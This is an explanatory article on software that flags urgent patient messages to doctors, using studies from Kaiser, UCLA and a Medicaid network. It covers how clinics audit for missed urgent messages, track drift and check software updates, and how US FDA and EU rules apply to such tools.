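Kaiser's doctors in Northern California began a programme called Desktop Medicine in 2019 and added a message classifier in May 2022. Nurses with triage experience had labelled more than 20,000 messages to train it. The software can give a message several labels, and a regional team handles the messages it can before the rest go to the patient's own doctor. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) describes 4.7 million messages from April to August 2023. The software labelled 359,144 of them (7.6%), or about 2,350 a day, as "emergent", for faster review.

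The 7.6% is the share of messages that the software flagged, and the share that was truly urgent can be very different. If only 3% of the messages were urgent, at least 60% of the flags were false alarms. Liu and colleagues do not report the software's accuracy or how many urgent messages it missed, and they do not compare the results with a period or a clinic without the software. They write that early labelling can shorten the time to clinical assessment, which is plausible, but they did not measure that time.

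The regional team reduced the doctors' load by resolving 31.9% of the messages it reviewed. Medical assistants and telephone staff resolved 21.4%, doctors on the team 7.2% and pharmacists 3.3%, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process*. The Permanente Medical Group, which runs the programme, funded the study.

Messages about medications can also be urgent, as with the refill request with the weak arm. Of the messages labelled emergent, 41% also had the label for medications. Medication messages were more likely than others to be labelled emergent, at 9.6% compared with 6.7%. A system that sent all medication messages to a pharmacy queue without checking urgency would have diverted nearly 150,000 messages that Kaiser's software marked for fast review. Some of those marks were surely false alarms, but the overlap is a strong argument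 for running the urgency model on every message.

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) uses a model to score the risk of each message sent to its primary care clinics, and moves messages scoring above 0.5 to the top of the staff's queue. Shah, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing artificial intelligence for clinical decision support*, built the model from 15,537 messages, of which 1,383 were high-risk according to a telephone triage checklist. In a pilot on over 15,000 messages, the model flagged 75% of the high-risk messages (sensitivity) and correctly left 99% of the others unflagged (specificity). Of the messages it flagged, 52% were high-risk (positive predictive value).

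Those three figures are consistent only if about 1.4% of the pilot messages were high-risk, compared with 8.9% of the development messages. In 10,000 messages like the pilot's, the system would catch about 107 high-risk ones, miss 36 and raise 99 false alarms. That is fewer than one false alarm per catch, which is a very light burden. Shah and colleagues conclude that such tools should aim for sensitivity, so a threshold below 0.5 would suit their goal better. They were still calculating the effect on reply times when they presented these results.

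### Counting the misses

Staff discover a false alarm when they open the flagged message. A missed urgent message looks like any other in the queue, and the nurse who opens it may phone the patient at once but has no reason to record that the software ranked it too low. A clinic can therefore learn from ordinary work what share of flagged messages are urgent (positive predictive value), but it has to check unflagged messages deliberately to learn what share of urgent messages the software flags (sensitivity).

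To check for missed urgent messages, a clinic audits the messages that the software didn't flag. It draws a random sample of them, mixes in some flagged ones so that reviewers can't guess the software's label, and has clinicians judge the urgency of each message. The clinicians should see only what was available when the message arrived, because knowing that a patient later had a stroke makes the warning signs seem obvious.

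Finding no urgent messages in the sample doesn't prove that there are none. If a share *m* of all unflagged messages is urgent, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones contain none is (1 − m)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of *m* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 300 clean messages, the miss rate among unflagged messages could still be 1%. (This bound is one-sided. The two-sided intervals used earlier would make it about 3.7/n.)

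Even if only 1% of unflagged messages are urgent, a system can miss a large share of all urgent messages, because most messages are unflagged and few are urgent. The example system flags 124 of 1,000 messages, 27 of them urgent, and leaves 876 unflagged. If 1% of those 876 are urgent, the system misses about nine urgent messages for every 27 it catches. The table shows how much a clean audit can establish about this system, treating the 27 catches as known.

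| Unflagged messages read, none urgent | Upper bound on miss rate among unflagged messages | Lowest sensitivity still plausible | Reading time at 4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 51% | 7 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 76% | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 91% | 67 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 97% | 200 hours |

The example system misses 3 of 30 urgent messages, which make up 0.34% of all the messages it leaves unflagged. An audit of 300 unflagged messages would find no urgent ones about 36% of the time, and the clinic might then wrongly conclude that the system misses almost nothing. If an audit of 1,000 found three urgent ones, the estimated sensitivity would be 91%, with an interval from about 78% to 98%.

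Kaiser's Northern California software left about 4.35 million messages without the emergent label in five months. If 1% of those were urgent, the software missed 43,500 urgent messages, or 284 a day. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 were urgent, reviewers would have to read 30,000 of them without finding an urgent one, which is more than nurses labelled to train the model.

If a model gives scores, an audit can take less reading, because reviewers can concentrate on the messages just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. The clinic then has to weight each group's results by the group's size. Suppose a month's unflagged messages include 1,000 with scores near the threshold and 9,000 with low scores, and reviewers read 300 of each. They find six urgent messages in the first group and none in the second. The best estimate is 1,000 × 6/300 = 20 misses. But finding none in the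 low-score sample is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 1% in that group, or 90 more misses. A clinic that audited only the messages near the threshold would not find a possible stroke that the model scored very low because the message began with a refill request.

A clinic can also check whether the software flagged messages from patients who went to an emergency department within a day or two of writing. This finds serious misses quickly and can supplement the random sample, but it can't replace it, because some of those visits are unrelated to the message and some patients with urgent problems never go to emergency.

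In a complete audit of this kind, Basu and colleagues had physicians read all 2,000 Medicaid messages so that they could count every hazard the software missed. The researchers, some of whom work at the health company Waymark, tested 13 methods, including a system already deployed in the patients' care network. They then considered a workflow in which staff would review any message that at least two methods flagged, and nobody would act on the rest.

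Of the remaining 244 messages, which the 13 methods had almost unanimously left unflagged, ten described hazards. That is about 4% (95% interval about 2% to 7%), half the rate in the whole set. Staff would still have had to review 878 of every 1,000 messages, and five hazards per 1,000 messages would have been missed. A simpler workflow, using one word-count model at a low threshold, would have sent staff 729 of every 1,000 messages and missed 12 hazards. Neither workflow would have saved staff much reading. The researchers had set 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity as the standard for working without a clinician, and no single method met both, nor did any of the hundreds of combinations they tried.

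### Rechecking after launch

A model that passed its audit in spring may fail in winter because patients' messages change over time, which is called drift. In the Northern California data, the standard deviation of the weekly share of messages about flu vaccines was 96% of the mean, compared with 43% for mpox and about 4% for medications. A new illness can bring symptoms that weren't in any of the urgent messages the model was trained on. The right response to the same message can also change, as a positive COVID-19 test called for a different response in 2020 than it does now.

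The easiest warning sign to track is the share of messages that the software flags each week, because counting flags doesn't require anyone to label messages. If a clinic receives 1,000 messages a week and the software normally flags 124, random variation alone will almost always leave the count between 93 and 155. The clinic should investigate a count outside that range, though the cause may be a real outbreak. A steady count is weak evidence that the model still works well, because the model can raise more false alarms while catching fewer urgent messages. The clinic should also track how many flagged messages are truly urgent and periodically repeat the audit of unflagged messages.

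Thresholds can fail even without an obvious change in the messages. The deployed system in Basu and colleagues' study included a controller trained with a penalty 25 times as large for a missed hazard as for a false alarm. The researchers used a separate set of messages from the same network to set one version's threshold for high sensitivity, then kept it fixed. On the 2,000 test messages, this version, labelled "sensitivity-optimised", found only 4 of the 165 hazards. Another version, which chose the action with the highest predicted reward, found 154 but flagged 91% of all messages.

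New software versions need the same check. Kaiser's programme had bimonthly updates, so at least two fell within the five months that Liu and colleagues studied. Accuracy measured before an update may not apply after it. The supplier of a commercial LLM may also retire the model that a clinic tested, and the replacement can label different messages as urgent even with the same prompt.

The clinic can keep a fixed set of labelled messages, including as many urgent ones as it can find, and run the old and new versions on it. It can then count the urgent messages that each version catches and the other misses. If the new version misses 14 that the old one caught, and catches four that the old one missed, a split this uneven would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.03), and the clinic should keep the old version or lower the new one's threshold. It can also run the new version in the background for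 a few weeks while staff keep using the old flags, and have a clinician read every message that the two versions classify differently. That takes much less reading than a full audit, but it won't find urgent messages that both versions miss.

Retraining on the clinic's own records also risks copying the old model's mistakes if the new model learns urgency from reply times. Once staff answer flagged messages first, a quick reply partly reflects the old model's flag. The new model would still seem accurate when tested on the same records. Labels from a blind audit avoid this problem. Shah and colleagues list the long-term effects of retraining among their open questions.

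### US and EU rules

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains four conditions that software must meet to avoid being counted as a medical device. It must not analyse images or signals such as heart tracings, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional review the reasons for its advice. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails the last condition, because there is too little time for such a review and people under pressure rely too much on automated suggestions. They may also fail to act because the software did not prompt them, so they could miss an urgent message that it did not flag.

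In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March briefing, officials said that software is a device if it detects a stroke or sepsis from a patient's information and alerts a clinician. They also said that the law does not explicitly exempt software that ranks patient information by priority. Such software could still be exempt if it meets all four of the law's conditions, and the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that gives a single risk score but meets the other conditions. An inbox tool that pages a nurse about a possible stroke is therefore a device, but the status of one that reorders routine messages is less clear. *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". Software that advises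 patients directly is a device under the guidance, although the FDA's other policies leave some low-risk products unregulated.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which means an outside body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision, such as missing a stroke, could cause serious harm or death. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also lists emergency healthcare triage systems as high-risk, but it is debatable whether this covers software that triages messages in an ordinary clinic's inbox.
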